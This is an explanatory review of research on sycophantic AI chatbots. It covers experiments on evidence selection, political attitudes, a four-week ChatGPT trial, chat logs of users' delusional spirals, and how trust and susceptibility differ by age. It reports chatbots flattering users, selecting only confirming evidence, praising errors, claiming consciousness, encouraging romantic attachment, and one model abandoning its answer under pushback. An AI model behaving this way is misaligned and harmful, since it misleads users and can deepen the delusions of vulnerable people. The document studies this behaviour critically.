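Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, start from a user whose expected slant is zero. The user has a theory and asks the AI for examples. The AI picks ones that fit the theory, and the user takes them for a fair sample of the world. Batista and Griffiths show mathematically that if 40 people in 100 start with a certain theory, about 40 will still hold it after talking to the AI, so the group learns nothing. But each person becomes steadily more certain of their own theory.

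In a version of a classic puzzle, 557 participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and tried to guess the rule behind them, which was that all three were even. Many people think of something narrower, such as "goes up by two". In each of two further rounds, GPT-5.1 gave participants another sequence that obeyed the rule, and they guessed again and rated their confidence from 0 to 100.

| How the AI chose the sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
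|---|---|---|
| At random from sequences of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions about sequences (ordinary GPT-5.1) | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People who saw random sequences found the rule five times as often as those with the ordinary chatbot. Most of them still failed, but they knew it. Someone who believes the rule is "goes up by two" feels vindicated after seeing 8, 10, 12, but would drop the theory at once after seeing 14, 2, 90. More people dropped out of the random group before giving a final confidence rating, which makes the exact figures less certain but probably doesn't explain so large a difference.

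In another version, the AI praised people's thinking but had no instructions about the sequences, and 11.8% of people found the rule. That is no worse than the result for the ordinary chatbot without such instructions. This again suggests that the choice of evidence does more harm than the compliments.

The ordinary chatbot helped people with the economic decisions but hindered them in the puzzle. In the puzzle, people depended on the AI because they could not test their own sequences, and one counterexample was more useful than any number of confirmations. In the economic tasks, 38% of the chatbot's arguments went against the user, and people could weigh them against what they knew about money and risk. The more sycophantic version in the economic experiment raised fewer opposing arguments, and its results were closer to what Batista and Griffiths predict. People's choices were as far apart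 as if nobody had consulted an AI, but they were more confident in those choices.

Beginners at a technical task are in a similar position to the people with the puzzle, because they may not know enough to notice what the chatbot leaves out. Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, asked 24 students to repair two faulty machine-learning programs, each with four planted mistakes. Every student used a highly sycophantic chatbot for one program and a less sycophantic one for the other. On average, students achieved 49% of the possible improvement with the less sycophantic chatbot and 5% with the highly sycophantic one, though the 5% could amount to no improvement. Afterwards, 71% of the students had noticed no difference between the chatbots.

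The study's design partly explains the size of that gap. A hidden program with access to the solutions identified each student's misconceptions and passed them to both chatbots. The less sycophantic chatbot was therefore more like a tutor with an answer key than an everyday chatbot, while the other praised mistakes the program had already identified. The researchers also asked students to write down their own theories first and encouraged them to share these with the chatbot, which gave the more sycophantic one something to agree with.

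Bo and colleagues also found that sycophancy reduced the confidence-weighted accuracy of students' beliefs less if the students used AI more often. This agrees with the better results of frequent users in the economic tasks. But only three of the 24 students used AI less than weekly, and the pattern did not appear in a simple count of correct beliefs.

### Political opinions

People hold stronger views about politics than about a tax calculation. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people. Participants discussed gun control, abortion, immigration or universal healthcare with a chatbot that either validated their view or questioned it (Hedrih, 2026, *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*). A control group talked about owning cats and dogs.

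Brief conversations with the sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and conversations with the disagreeable one did the opposite. The economic experiment found no such divergence. But in the political experiments, the researchers had instructed the chatbot to be sycophantic. The first two of these experiments also included a chatbot with no special instructions, and Conlon and Schwardmann note that such standard models had no effect on attitudes. An ordinary chatbot may therefore be harmless even in politics, at least in one short conversation, while one designed to agree may do more harm there than in decisions about savings or taxes.

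In the third experiment, some chatbots offered facts and others only agreed or disagreed. One-sided facts were the main reason that attitudes became more extreme, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. Results from the puzzle and the economic tasks supported the same conclusion.

Naveed and Fain found that people's views moved less with a newer model. In their study, 200 people discussed social media moderation, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. The AI's level of sycophancy did not significantly affect how often they changed their opinions, although people who talked to the objective version were more likely to lose confidence than those who talked to the unmodified one. The groups may have been too small to detect a moderate effect on opinions, and the topics were less tied to party loyalty than abortion or gun control.

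The experiments by Rathje and colleagues also cast doubt on how well people discount flattery. Participants saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. People can correct for a slant only if they notice it, and they may mistake a slant towards their own opinion for good sense. Even someone who thinks chatbots in general are unreliable could make this mistake about one that agrees with them on politics or a quarrel with a friend.

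## Dependence and delusion among heavy users

Most of the experiments described so far lasted a few minutes. The longest lasted three weeks and detected no role for prior trust. The best evidence that trusting users fare worse comes from a longer trial and from studies of people who talk to chatbots a lot. These studies find trust and harm in the same people, but it is hard to tell from them which came first.

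### A month with ChatGPT

In 2025, researchers at MIT and OpenAI published a preregistered trial in which nearly 1,000 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. According to OpenAI, the purpose was to learn how product features, such as the model's personality, and types of use affect people's psychological state. The researchers randomly assigned participants to nine groups of about 110 people, each combining a mode (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) with a type of conversation (personal, impersonal or any topic they liked).

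The trial measured four outcomes: loneliness, socialising with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use. On average, participants were less lonely by the end, but everyone used a chatbot, so their loneliness might have fallen without one. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones did, but tended to make them less dependent. People who used the chatbot more each day reported more loneliness, dependence and problematic use, and socialised less, whatever kind of chatbot they had.

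In an exploratory analysis, people who trusted the chatbot more also tended to become more emotionally dependent on it. This is the most direct support from a trial of this length for the idea that trusting users fare worse.

But the trial's randomization doesn't strengthen its evidence about trust. It randomly assigned who got a voice and who discussed personal matters, but not how much people trusted the AI. Similarly, if a randomized trial of a heart drug found that smokers died sooner in both groups, its evidence about smoking would be no better than a survey's, because the trial didn't assign anyone to smoke.

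The timing of the trust measure also matters, because if people rated the chatbot after they had started using it, dependence could have raised their trust. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) describes the measure as "baseline trust", which would mean trust before use, but this conflicts with the first version of the trial's own paper. It is therefore safer not to treat the result as evidence about prior trust.

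The trial also did not vary how sycophantic the chatbot was, so even if trust did make people more dependent, agreement may not have been the cause. They might have valued the chatbot's patience or its availability in the middle of the night.

### Does more use make people lonelier?

The press paid more attention to the link between daily use and loneliness than to the link with trust, but both have a similar weakness. MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI Study Finds Links Between ChatGPT Use and Loneliness* reports that Cathy Mengying Fang, one of the trial's authors, was wary of people concluding that more use necessarily does harm. Ophir, Tikochinski and colleagues, in *Balancing promise and concern in AI therapy*, argue that lonely people may simply have used the chatbot more.

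One of their arguments is weaker than it looks. The trial's analysis predicted people's final scores while controlling for their initial scores, and Ophir and colleagues wanted it to predict the change instead. They imagine a man whose loneliness falls from 32, the highest possible score, to 22. He has improved a lot but is still lonelier than most people, so his heavy use might seem to go with loneliness. However, controlling for the initial score compares him with other people who started at 32. The equation is

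final loneliness = a + b × initial loneliness + c × daily use

and subtracting initial loneliness from both sides gives

change in loneliness = a + (b − 1) × initial loneliness + c × daily use

The link with daily use, c, is the same in both, so switching to change scores would not have altered it as long as the analysis still controlled for the starting point.

Adjusting for initial loneliness doesn't rule out other explanations for the link between chatbot use and loneliness. Someone whose partner leaves in the second week of a study may become lonelier and also talk to the chatbot more, and a score from before the break-up can't account for that. A short questionnaire also measures initial loneliness imperfectly. The experiment in which people gave up AI assistants for two weeks and felt less lonely is better evidence, because it randomly assigned who gave them up for longer.

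Ophir and colleagues also point out how little people used the chatbot. The average was 5.32 minutes a day, or about two and a half hours over four weeks, and even the most engaged participant averaged less than 28 minutes a day. The trial therefore provides little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours every night.

### Chat logs from people who came to harm

The most detailed evidence about such users comes from their own conversations. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied the logs of 19 people who had reported psychological harm from chatbots, or whose families had. Some answered a survey seeking such cases, and others came through the Human Line Project, a non-profit for people emotionally harmed by AI. The logs contain 391,562 messages, an average of more than 20,000 per person. Half of the conversations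 had 14 messages or fewer, but the average was 82, so a small share of very long conversations must account for much of the total.

About half of the participants developed pseudoscientific theories, such as one about travelling faster than light. One user started by writing fiction with the chatbot and came to believe it was a conscious version of a character. Another died by suicide while messaging it.

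Moore and colleagues read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes, each describing something a user or chatbot might do in a message, such as expressing loneliness or claiming to be conscious. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, read every message with the three before it and scored how well each code fitted from 0 to 10. A score of 7 counted as a match for most codes and 9 for the more sensitive ones. The researchers checked 560 of these judgments and agreed with 77.9% of them. Agreement beyond chance (Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect) was 0.57, close to the 0.61 the researchers achieved among themselves on a similar measure. Agreement was far lower for some codes, such as 0.08 for a chatbot misrepresenting its abilities.

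Six of the codes concern sycophancy. The paper gives the share of chatbot messages with at least one of them as more than 70% in one place and more than 80% in another. Both figures are high, but the share that was truly sycophantic is probably lower, because one of the six codes covers a chatbot summarising what the user said to show that it understood, as a good listener would. This appeared in 36.3% of chatbot messages. A clearer sign of sycophancy is that chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the conversation in 37.5% of their messages. One chatbot compared a user's idea to the kind that becomes intellectual property worth billions.

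The chatbots also often encouraged attachment. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was conscious. Conversations went on more than twice as long after either side sent a romantic message. Romance may keep people talking, or people who are already absorbed may be more likely to become romantic.

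Where the researchers could identify the model, most conversations were with GPT-4o, which other models have since overtaken. *DelusionEval* (2026) therefore tested newer chatbots on 677 conversation histories from the transcripts of 18 people who had reported such spirals. The chatbots still showed behaviours associated with spirals. Because the test starts from conversations that have already gone wrong, it measures how a chatbot acts during a spiral, not how often it would start one.

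### What a sample of harmed people can't show

Moore and colleagues chose people because they had been harmed, and excluded logs with no sign of delusion. Therefore 100% of their sample showed signs of delusion, and that figure can't be used to estimate the risk to an ordinary user. Estimating that risk requires dividing the number of cases by the number of users, which is unknown here. The number of cases is also uncertain, because many people who come to harm never report it, and some of the most deeply deluded may not think anything is wrong.

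The sample also lacks a comparison group. Suppose all 19 people had trusted their chatbot highly before things went wrong. If only 20% of similar heavy users trusted theirs that much, this would be striking evidence that high trust is linked to harm. If 90% did, there would be about a 14% chance (0.9¹⁹) of finding 19 out of 19 even if trust made no difference. The same problem applies to sycophancy, since nobody counted how often the chatbots flattered heavy users who stayed well.

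None of the 28 codes measured trust either, and the logs contain only mixed hints about it. The person who began with fiction seems to have started out playing, not believing that the chatbot was reliable. Another participant, who had come to suspect that the chatbot had lied, excused it and wrote that "a better and true friend wouldn't just turn their back after one fight". This person's attachment seems to have outlasted at least some of their trust. A warning that chatbots can be wrong might do little for someone in this position.

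### Who gets more agreement

How often a chatbot flatters people also depends on what they talk about and how they talk. In a random sample of a million conversations with Claude, Anthropic found that about 6% sought personal guidance and that Claude was sycophantic in 9% of those. The rate was far higher in conversations about relationships and spirituality. In those about relationships, Claude sometimes helped people see romantic intent in ordinary friendliness.

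Most conversations about spirituality are presumably harmless, but every participant in the study by Moore and colleagues had discussed awakening, consciousness or other metaphysical themes with a chatbot. There is often no fact on these subjects that the chatbot could use to correct someone.

Users can also push for agreement. Some criticise Claude's first assessment, and others supply a lot of detail that favours their side. In one conversation, a user asked whether some texts they had sent were anxious and clingy, and an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, changed its answer under pressure. The rate of sycophancy was twice as high in conversations with pushback. Part of this difference may come from how sycophancy was measured, because Anthropic's classifier considered whether Claude held its position when challenged, which Claude can fail to do only if a user challenges it.

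People pushed back in 21% of conversations about relationships and 15% of those on other topics. If pushback raised the sycophancy rate from 9% to 18% on every topic, this difference would add only about half a percentage point to the rate for relationships (0.06 × 9). The actual rate for relationships was 25%, so pushback explains little of the gap unless it has a much larger effect in those conversations. One-sided accounts, which Claude can't check, seem a more likely reason.

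Someone who believed Claude was competent and honest would also have some reason to accept its first answer instead of pushing for agreement. Users who argue until they get the answer they want may receive more sycophancy even though they defer to the AI less. In the formula for total burden, they would have a higher rate of unwarranted agreement without being more trusting.

Anthropic's analysis kept only one conversation per user. This gives a better picture of users in general, but someone who talks to Claude every night counts the same as someone who visited once. The figures therefore can't show whether heavy users get more sycophancy per conversation. They also come from transcripts, so they don't show what people did afterward.

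### Three ways to explain the link

Trust may lead to harm because people who believe a chatbot is reliable may tell it more, take more of its advice and check less of it with friends. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of people with AI companions, describes participants coming to treat their companion's judgments and advice as reliable. Signs of this trust occurred together with relational harm 21 times, and signs of emotional dependence did so 25 times. But these counts don't show which came first, and the study describes trust as growing during the relationship.

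Heavy use may itself produce both dependence and trust. Someone who talks to a chatbot for two hours a day gets used to it, begins to trust it, and has less time for other people. *The User-In-Context Framework* cites research in which users came to trust a chatbot more and tell it more about themselves over time. But time is a crude measure of dependence. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), young adults' self-reported dependence on AI did not match measures based on how long they used it. Someone who uses a chatbot all day to write code may need it less than someone who asks it for reassurance every night.

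Finally, loneliness or illness may produce both trust and harm. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots and found that amount of use did not directly predict loneliness, but neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and low mood), the size of people's social networks and problematic use were linked to it. One participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* was sad to be confiding in an AI because "it feels like I have no one else". Illness could work the same way. Someone who is becoming manic may talk to a chatbot all night, believe everything it says about their genius and lose their job, but they might have lost it because of the mania even without the chatbot.

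An example with invented numbers shows how large a misleading link between trust and dependence could be. Of 1,000 users, 200 are lonely. Among the lonely, 60% trust the chatbot highly and 30% become dependent on it. Among the other 800, 20% trust it highly and 5% become dependent. Within each group, trust makes no difference to who becomes dependent. Yet in the whole sample, 44 of the 280 trusting users become dependent (16%), compared with 56 of the 720 others (8%). Researchers who did not measure loneliness would find that trusting users had about twice the risk.

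In their pure forms, the three explanations predict different results:

| What researchers could do | If trust leads to harm | If heavy use produces both | If loneliness or illness produces both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure trust before people first use a chatbot, and compare people who are equally lonely and use it equally | Trusting people become more dependent | No difference | No difference |
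| Randomly assign some people to use it less | Dependence falls but trust does not | Both fall | Neither changes |
| Randomly show some people the chatbot's mistakes, keeping their use the same | Dependence falls | No change | No change |

Researchers would need to measure trust, use, loneliness and mental health repeatedly, starting before heavy use begins. Most heavy users began long ago, so a study would have to recruit people who are new to chatbots, or follow existing users when a company releases a different model. Ophir and colleagues also call for experiments that randomize how long people use a chatbot. Such experiments would probably have to reduce people's use, because it would be unethical to assign a vulnerable person to spend eight hours a day with an agreeable chatbot.

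Loneliness and trust may well both contribute to the harm. A lonely person might start talking to a chatbot for company, come to trust it through long use, and then believe it when it says that nobody else understands them. Trust would then cause some of the harm even though loneliness came first, but the available evidence doesn't show how much.

### Severe harm to a few, small harm to many

The three-week trial and the chat logs show such different kinds of harm that evidence about one is little help in judging the other. In the trial, people with a sycophantic AI were on average slightly less satisfied with their social lives. The people in the logs lost weeks or months and damaged their relationships and careers, and one of them died.

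Averages almost completely hide rare, severe harm. Suppose that within a month 1 user in 10,000 suffers a breakdown that lowers their satisfaction from 6 to 1. The average would fall by 0.0005 points, which no experiment would detect. A trial with 1,000 people would have less than a 10% chance of including even one such person. Yet at that rate, 100,000 of ChatGPT's billion weekly users would suffer a breakdown.

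Even a trial of 1,000 people in which nobody came to severe harm would be only modestly reassuring, because the true risk could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, or 3 million people in a billion. Trials also tend to be short, and people in crisis are unlikely to sign up.

Harm can be concentrated in a few people because it may require several conditions at once. Suppose that severe harm requires very heavy use (1 person in 50), an existing vulnerability such as a history of psychosis (1 in 50), and a chatbot that endorses the wrong idea (1 time in 4). If these are unrelated, 1 user in 10,000 comes to severe harm. But isolated or unwell people may be more likely to become heavy users. If 1 in 5 vulnerable people uses a chatbot very heavily, the risk rises tenfold, to 1 in 1,000, but still falls only on vulnerable heavy users.

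If a billion people each become slightly less willing to apologise, no single case will make the news, but the total harm could be large. The severe cases have attracted far more political attention. Moore and colleagues mention seven lawsuits against OpenAI and a letter from 42 US state attorneys general. Some of the best-known deaths were of teenagers, which helps explain the demand for protections for minors.

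Trust could raise the risk of severe harm and still be a poor guide to who will suffer it. If a fifth of a million users trusted AI highly, and this doubled their risk from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, there would be 40 severe cases among the 200,000 trusting users and 80 among the other 800,000. Two-thirds of the victims would not be especially trusting, and 9,998 of every 10,000 trusting users would not suffer severe harm.

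## Older adults, younger adults and teenagers

A company can't see how much someone trusts its chatbot, but it may know or be able to estimate the person's age. The evidence suggests that age is a poor substitute for trust when deciding which users to concentrate on protecting. Younger adults seem to trust AI slightly more than older adults do, and they use it far more. Yet in an experiment comparing the two groups, AI changed the older adults' judgments at least as much.

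### Trusting AI and using it

Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025). Younger people reported trusting AI more, using it more and understanding it better. The researchers' summary, *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (2025), describes trusting AI as being willing to, for example, rely on its output or share information with it. That is closer to reliance than to a belief that AI is competent or honest, so younger people may report more trust partly because they use AI more.

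Even on this definition, trust and use do not always go together. Among employees, the correlation between trusting AI at work and using it often was 0.46, so differences in one account for about a fifth of the differences in the other. Between 2022 and 2024, more employees started using AI, but their average trust in it for work fell slightly, from 4.5 to 4.3. Gillespie and colleagues think trust fell because people encountered AI's mistakes.

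Pew Research Center's *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (2026) has more detailed figures, from a survey of 5,119 American adults in February 2026:

| | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ever use chatbots | 66% | 61% | 42% | 23% |
| Use them daily | 31% | 34% | 19% | 7% |
| Use them for medical advice | 27% | 25% | 17% | 11% |
| Use them for emotional support or advice | 20% | 13% | 4% | 2% |
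| Very or extremely confident in using them | 31% | 23% | 12% | 6% |
| Expect AI to be bad for society | 48% | 39% | 38% | 35% |

Adults under 30 are among the heaviest users of AI and are also the most pessimistic about what it will do to society. The survey is good evidence about use but weak evidence about trust, because it covered people's views on AI's future effects and not whether they believed what chatbots told them.

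The gap between age groups also depends on the kind of advice. About 30% of chatbot users under 30 use chatbots for emotional support or advice, compared with about 9% of users aged 65 or over. For medical advice, the figures are 41% and 48%. Few older people use chatbots, but those who do seem at least as likely as younger users to ask for medical advice.

Older chatbot users may also differ from older people in general. In *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) found that among Americans of all ages who don't use chatbots, 60% give lack of interest as a major reason, followed by worries about privacy and accuracy. If the people with the most doubts stay away, the 23% of over-65s who use chatbots probably trust them more than the other 77% would. Average trust among all older people would then understate trust among those a chatbot could mislead.

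### Judging the same chatbots

People who answer a survey may have different kinds of AI in mind. Anthis, Díaz and Shelby (2026) avoided this in *COMPANIONSIM* by showing people of different ages the same conversations. They had a language model write 2,240 conversations between a user and a chatbot. In most, the chatbot behaved like a companion, for instance by validating the user's feelings or claiming to have feelings of its own. In the larger of two studies, 3,646 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, India and Nigeria each rated ten conversations.

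Older people trusted the chatbots less but found them slightly more likable and humanlike. The published figures give the change per year of age. If the relationship is a straight line, a 65-year-old's ratings would differ from a 25-year-old's by these amounts:

| Rating | Difference (points) |
|---|---|
| Willingness to rely on the chatbot (cognitive trust) | −0.24 |
| Willingness to confide in it (affective trust) | −0.30 |
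| Likability | +0.08 |
| Humanlikeness | +0.10 |

These differences are unlikely to be due to chance, but they are small. Nigerian participants' cognitive trust was 0.54 points higher than that of Americans, more than twice the difference associated with a 40-year age gap. The estimates compare people who reported similar expertise in AI and similar enthusiasm for new technology. Since older people tend to have less experience with AI, the age gap may be larger without these adjustments.

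In the smaller study, of 628 Americans, companion-like behaviour made chatbots less likable, less humanlike and less trustworthy to the older half of participants, and made no significant difference to the younger half. This is weak evidence that older people see through flattery, because a direct test found a clear age difference only for humanlikeness. The participants were also reading conversations that they believed other people had had, and someone who dislikes seeing a chatbot call a stranger "my dear" may still enjoy being told that their own decision was brave.

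### Who checks the answers

Many people who trust a chatbot don't check what it tells them. Two-thirds of the employees in the survey by Gillespie and colleagues admitted relying on AI output at work without evaluating it. Only about half said they regularly engaged critically with AI, and the share was similar among students, most of whom were in higher education. These figures are self-reported, and people know they ought to check, so the true figures are probably worse.

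In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 adults aged 19 to 78 six factual questions that chatbots are prone to get wrong, such as which country has the most forest per person. A chatbot's answer appeared beside each question, and three of the six answers were wrong. Participants could look anywhere else online, and a browser extension logged the pages they opened.

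Most people behaved the same way throughout, with 82 consulting a source other than AI for all six questions and 63 never doing so. Whether people checked depended on their trust in chatbots, but not detectably on whether the chatbot was right. By a rough calculation from the published model, someone with average trust consulted a non-AI source for a little over half of the questions, and someone one standard deviation above average did so for a little over a third. More trusting people were also more likely to ask the same chatbot further questions, which is a weak check if that chatbot made the mistake.

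Yazan and colleagues call this prior trust, but they measured it after the questions, so some of the distrust may have come from catching the chatbot in an error. The participants were also unusually careful. They had agreed to install a tracking program, a button on every page invited them to search the web, and the researchers excluded anyone who rushed through and agreed with the chatbot every time.

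The study can't show whether older people check answers more or less often, because the researchers left age out of their models. Older participants did tend to know a little less about chatbots (a correlation of −0.20), and people who knew less were more often misled by wrong answers, even though they checked about as often. An older user might therefore check as often as a younger one but find it harder to decide which source to believe. More checking did not always go with greater accuracy, since people who tended to consult a second AI were more accurate but those who visited a larger number of ordinary websites were not.

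Half of the participants had a warm chatbot that used emojis and opened with "Amazing question!" When its answer was wrong, the odds that people agreed with it were about twice as high as with a neutral chatbot, although participants' accuracy was not clearly lower. Only seven people mentioned the chatbot's manner when explaining how they decided whom to believe.

### Changing the minds of older and younger adults

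*Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues, 2026) tested how far AI sways people of different ages, which surveys and ratings don't show. The participants, in Japan, were 56 students aged 19 to 28 and 74 people aged 65 to 83. Everyone considered two moral dilemmas. In one, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a switch that diverts it towards a single person. In the other, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a footbridge into the trolley's path.

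Participants rated from 1 to 6 how appropriate it would be to sacrifice one person. They then watched a recording of ChatGPT writing an argument for the opposite view, read the argument aloud and rated the dilemma again. The researchers counted a judgment as reversed if it crossed the middle of the scale.

| | Younger adults | Older adults |
|---|---|---|
| Had used a language model before | 84% | 12% |
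| Average trust in AI (from 5 to 35) | 23.5 | 23.1 |
| Reversed their judgment about the switch | 23% | 39% |
| Reversed their judgment about the footbridge | 32% | 41% |

The two groups differed greatly in experience but hardly at all in trust. A randomly chosen younger participant would be more trusting than a randomly chosen older one about 53% of the time, so age predicts trust little better than a coin toss. Given sampling error, the true figure could be as high as about 63%.

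Older adults reversed more of their judgments than younger adults, but the difference across both dilemmas was not statistically significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.08). Measuring how far ratings moved, including shifts that did not cross the midpoint, gave a clearer result. Older adults' ratings moved further than younger adults' in the switch dilemma and about as far in the footbridge dilemma.

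This is surprising because the older adults had been more confident in their first judgments, and confidence usually makes people harder to persuade. Here too, each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale cut the odds of a reversal on the switch by about 43%. Once the researchers adjusted for confidence, experience and other traits, the odds of a reversal on the switch were 4.6 times as high for older adults as for younger ones. But the plausible range runs from 1.4 to 15, so the difference could be modest or enormous.

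### The role of cognitive function

Before the dilemmas, every participant took a standard ten-part intelligence test that included vocabulary, arithmetic and memory for digits. Older adults who changed their minds about the footbridge had scored lower on nine of the ten parts than those who did not. Across all participants, those who scored 15 points higher on overall IQ had about 60% lower odds of reversing that judgment. Cognitive function made no clear difference in the switch dilemma, or among the younger adults.

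Tamura and colleagues suggest that people who find it tiring to reason through a hard problem leave some of the reasoning to the AI and accept its argument if it seems good enough. Nobody in the study had dementia, and the older group's average IQ was 116, well above the norm of 100 for their age. If lower cognitive function makes people easier to sway, the effect could be larger among older adults in general. Age would then matter mainly because some older people's thinking has declined, and an 80-year-old without that decline might need no more protection than a student.

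The experiment is too small to settle much of this. The researchers estimated that it could reliably detect a difference between age groups only if the odds of a reversal were about 3.5 times as high in one group as in the other. Across both dilemmas, 28% of younger adults' judgments and 40% of older adults' judgments reversed. The older adults' figure would have had to be about 57% to reach that threshold. Detecting a difference as small as the one observed would take roughly 140 people in each group.

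The same goes for trust, which did not significantly predict who changed their minds. The results are compatible with anything from a 15% reduction in the odds of a reversal to a doubling of them for each extra standard deviation of trust. The far larger study of conspiracy dialogues found that trusting people changed their minds more, and a study of 130 people could easily have missed an effect of that size. Participants in the smaller study also rated their trust after reading the AI's arguments, so the arguments may have affected the ratings.

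The experiment also cannot separate age from unfamiliarity with language models. Only nine older adults had used one and only nine younger adults had not, so the comparison rests on 18 people who were unusual for their age group. Many of the other older adults were seeing ChatGPT for the first time, and the novelty may have made it more impressive. The study had no group that gave ratings twice without hearing an argument, and none that heard the same argument from a person. Some people would have changed their ratings anyway, and others may have felt that the researcher sitting with them expected it.

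Most importantly for sycophancy, the AI contradicted everyone. People who give way to a well-made objection may be open-minded, and these dilemmas have no right answer, so giving way is not a mistake. People who tire of arguing with a machine might also be glad to hear that they were right all along, so flattery could sway them too. But people who seldom revise their judgments could be just as receptive to praise for them.

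### Estimating the burden by age

Pew's figures can stand in for amount of use in the total burden formula. Susceptibility to sycophancy is unknown for every age group, so we can only calculate how much it would have to differ between groups to change their ranking.

The table starts with the case where all three groups are equally susceptible and the other terms are equal, so the burden is proportional to the share of people who use chatbots in each way. The fourth column doubles the susceptibility of people aged 65 or over, and the last column shows how many times as susceptible as people under 30 they would have to be to bear the same burden.

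| Use of chatbots | 18–29 | 50–64 | 65+ | 65+ if twice as susceptible | Ratio needed to match 18–29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support or advice | 20 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Medical advice | 27 | 17 | 11 | 22 | 2.5 |
| Any use | 66 | 42 | 23 | 46 | 2.9 |

If all age groups are equally susceptible, the youngest adults bear the largest burden in every row. If the oldest group is twice as susceptible as the others, it moves from last to second for medical advice and general use, and ties with people aged 50 to 64 for emotional support. The youngest group still ranks first in every row. For emotional support, the oldest group would have to be ten times as susceptible to overtake it. That is far larger than any difference in the moral dilemma experiment, where older adults reversed their judgments about 1.4 times as often as younger adults.

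The ranking is less certain for medical advice because errors probably do more harm to older people, who tend to take more medicines and recover more slowly from mistakes. If they were twice as susceptible and each error harmed them 25% more, their burden would slightly exceed that of the youngest group (27.5 against 27).

These burdens are averaged over everyone of a given age, including people who never use a chatbot. The order can be different for individual users. If older users were twice as susceptible, the typical older user would have more than twice the younger user's burden, because 48% of older users ask for medical advice, compared with 41% of younger users. A government trying to prevent the most harm might still start with young adults, but a company deciding how its chatbot should answer a 75-year-old would have reason to be especially careful.

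The figures also count people who ever use a chatbot for some purpose, regardless of how often. Younger users are more likely to use chatbots daily, so the age gap in conversations is probably wider than the gap in users. The gap in users may be narrowing in relative terms. According to Pew Research Center, use rose from 12% in 2024 to 23% in 2026 among people aged 65 or over, and from 55% to 66% among those under 30, though the wording of the question changed slightly.

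The main adult trials can't reliably show how susceptibility differs between older and younger adults. Most participants in the Stanford experiments and in the work of Logg and colleagues were under 65. The three-week trial matched the American population in age, so roughly 150 of the 682 people who used a sycophantic or neutral AI should have been 65 or older. With that many, the trial could reliably have detected an age difference in the shift towards AI advice only if the effects on older adults and everyone else differed by about one point, nearly three times the average effect.

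### Teenagers

It is hard to estimate even how many teenagers ask chatbots for personal advice. Searching for information is one of the main things American teenagers do with chatbots, as it is for adults, according to earlier Pew research that Gottfried and colleagues cite. That does not show how many ask about a falling-out with a friend or what to do when they feel worthless, the conversations where sycophancy could do the most harm. The nearest adult figure is that 20% of people aged 18 to 29 use chatbots for emotional support or advice. That group includes 28-year-olds with jobs and children, so the share among 14-year-olds could be higher or lower.

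Teenagers' susceptibility is even harder to infer from studies of adults. The Stanford experiments, the three-week trial and the experiment on economic decisions all recruited adults, and the youngest participant in the moral dilemma experiment was 19. Extending that last experiment's age trend to younger people would imply that a 14-year-old is even harder to persuade than a university student, which few parents or teachers would accept without evidence.

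Teenagers may also have a lot of experience with chatbots but little with the subjects they ask about, a combination few adults share. In the economic experiment, people who used AI less frequently benefited less from an ordinary chatbot, so a 15-year-old who uses one every day for homework might do well. But the same 15-year-old may be asking about a first relationship, with no experience to compare the chatbot's judgment against. A 75-year-old who has just started using ChatGPT is often in the opposite position, with little experience of chatbots but a lot of experience with quarrels, and a single scale of "experience" would miss the difference.

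Researchers could run an experiment on teenagers without exposing them to extra flattery. They could randomly assign some to an ordinary chatbot, some to a less agreeable one and some to no chatbot, and limit the conversations to minor disagreements. They would need parental consent, and the teenagers whose parents agree may not be the ones who confide in a chatbot at night. They would also need to recruit enough adults for the same experiment, because a study of teenagers alone could not show that they are more susceptible than anyone else. A later section covers the rules for minors that lawmakers have written without waiting for such results.

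## Warnings and less agreeable models for everyone

A company that can't tell which users are most susceptible can still warn all of them that its chatbot flatters people, or make the chatbot less flattering. A warning helps only if users read it, believe it and apply it to their own conversation. A change to the model reaches everyone, but some users may like the new version less and switch to another chatbot.

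Researchers can also use warnings to test whether trust matters. If the influence of an AI's agreement depends on trust, then lowering a randomly chosen group's trust should reduce that influence.

### Three banners above the chat

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues ran such a test with 2,610 people for *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026). Each person discussed a real conflict from their life with GPT-4o for eight turns. The researchers told the AI to treat whatever the user had done as reasonable and justified, as in the live chat in the Stanford experiments.

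One group saw no banner. A second saw the banner "This chatbot is AI, not human" above the chat throughout the conversation. A third saw a banner warning that the AI "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". A fourth saw the same warning with an added sentence about harm to people's relationships and well-being.

The table compares each banner with no banner, in standard deviations (d). Brackets give the 95% margins of error where the researchers reported them.

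| Outcome | "AI, not human" | Sycophancy warning | Warning plus harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral trust | no clear change | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Performance trust | no clear change | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Seeing the AI as objective | no clear change | −0.11 | −0.11 |
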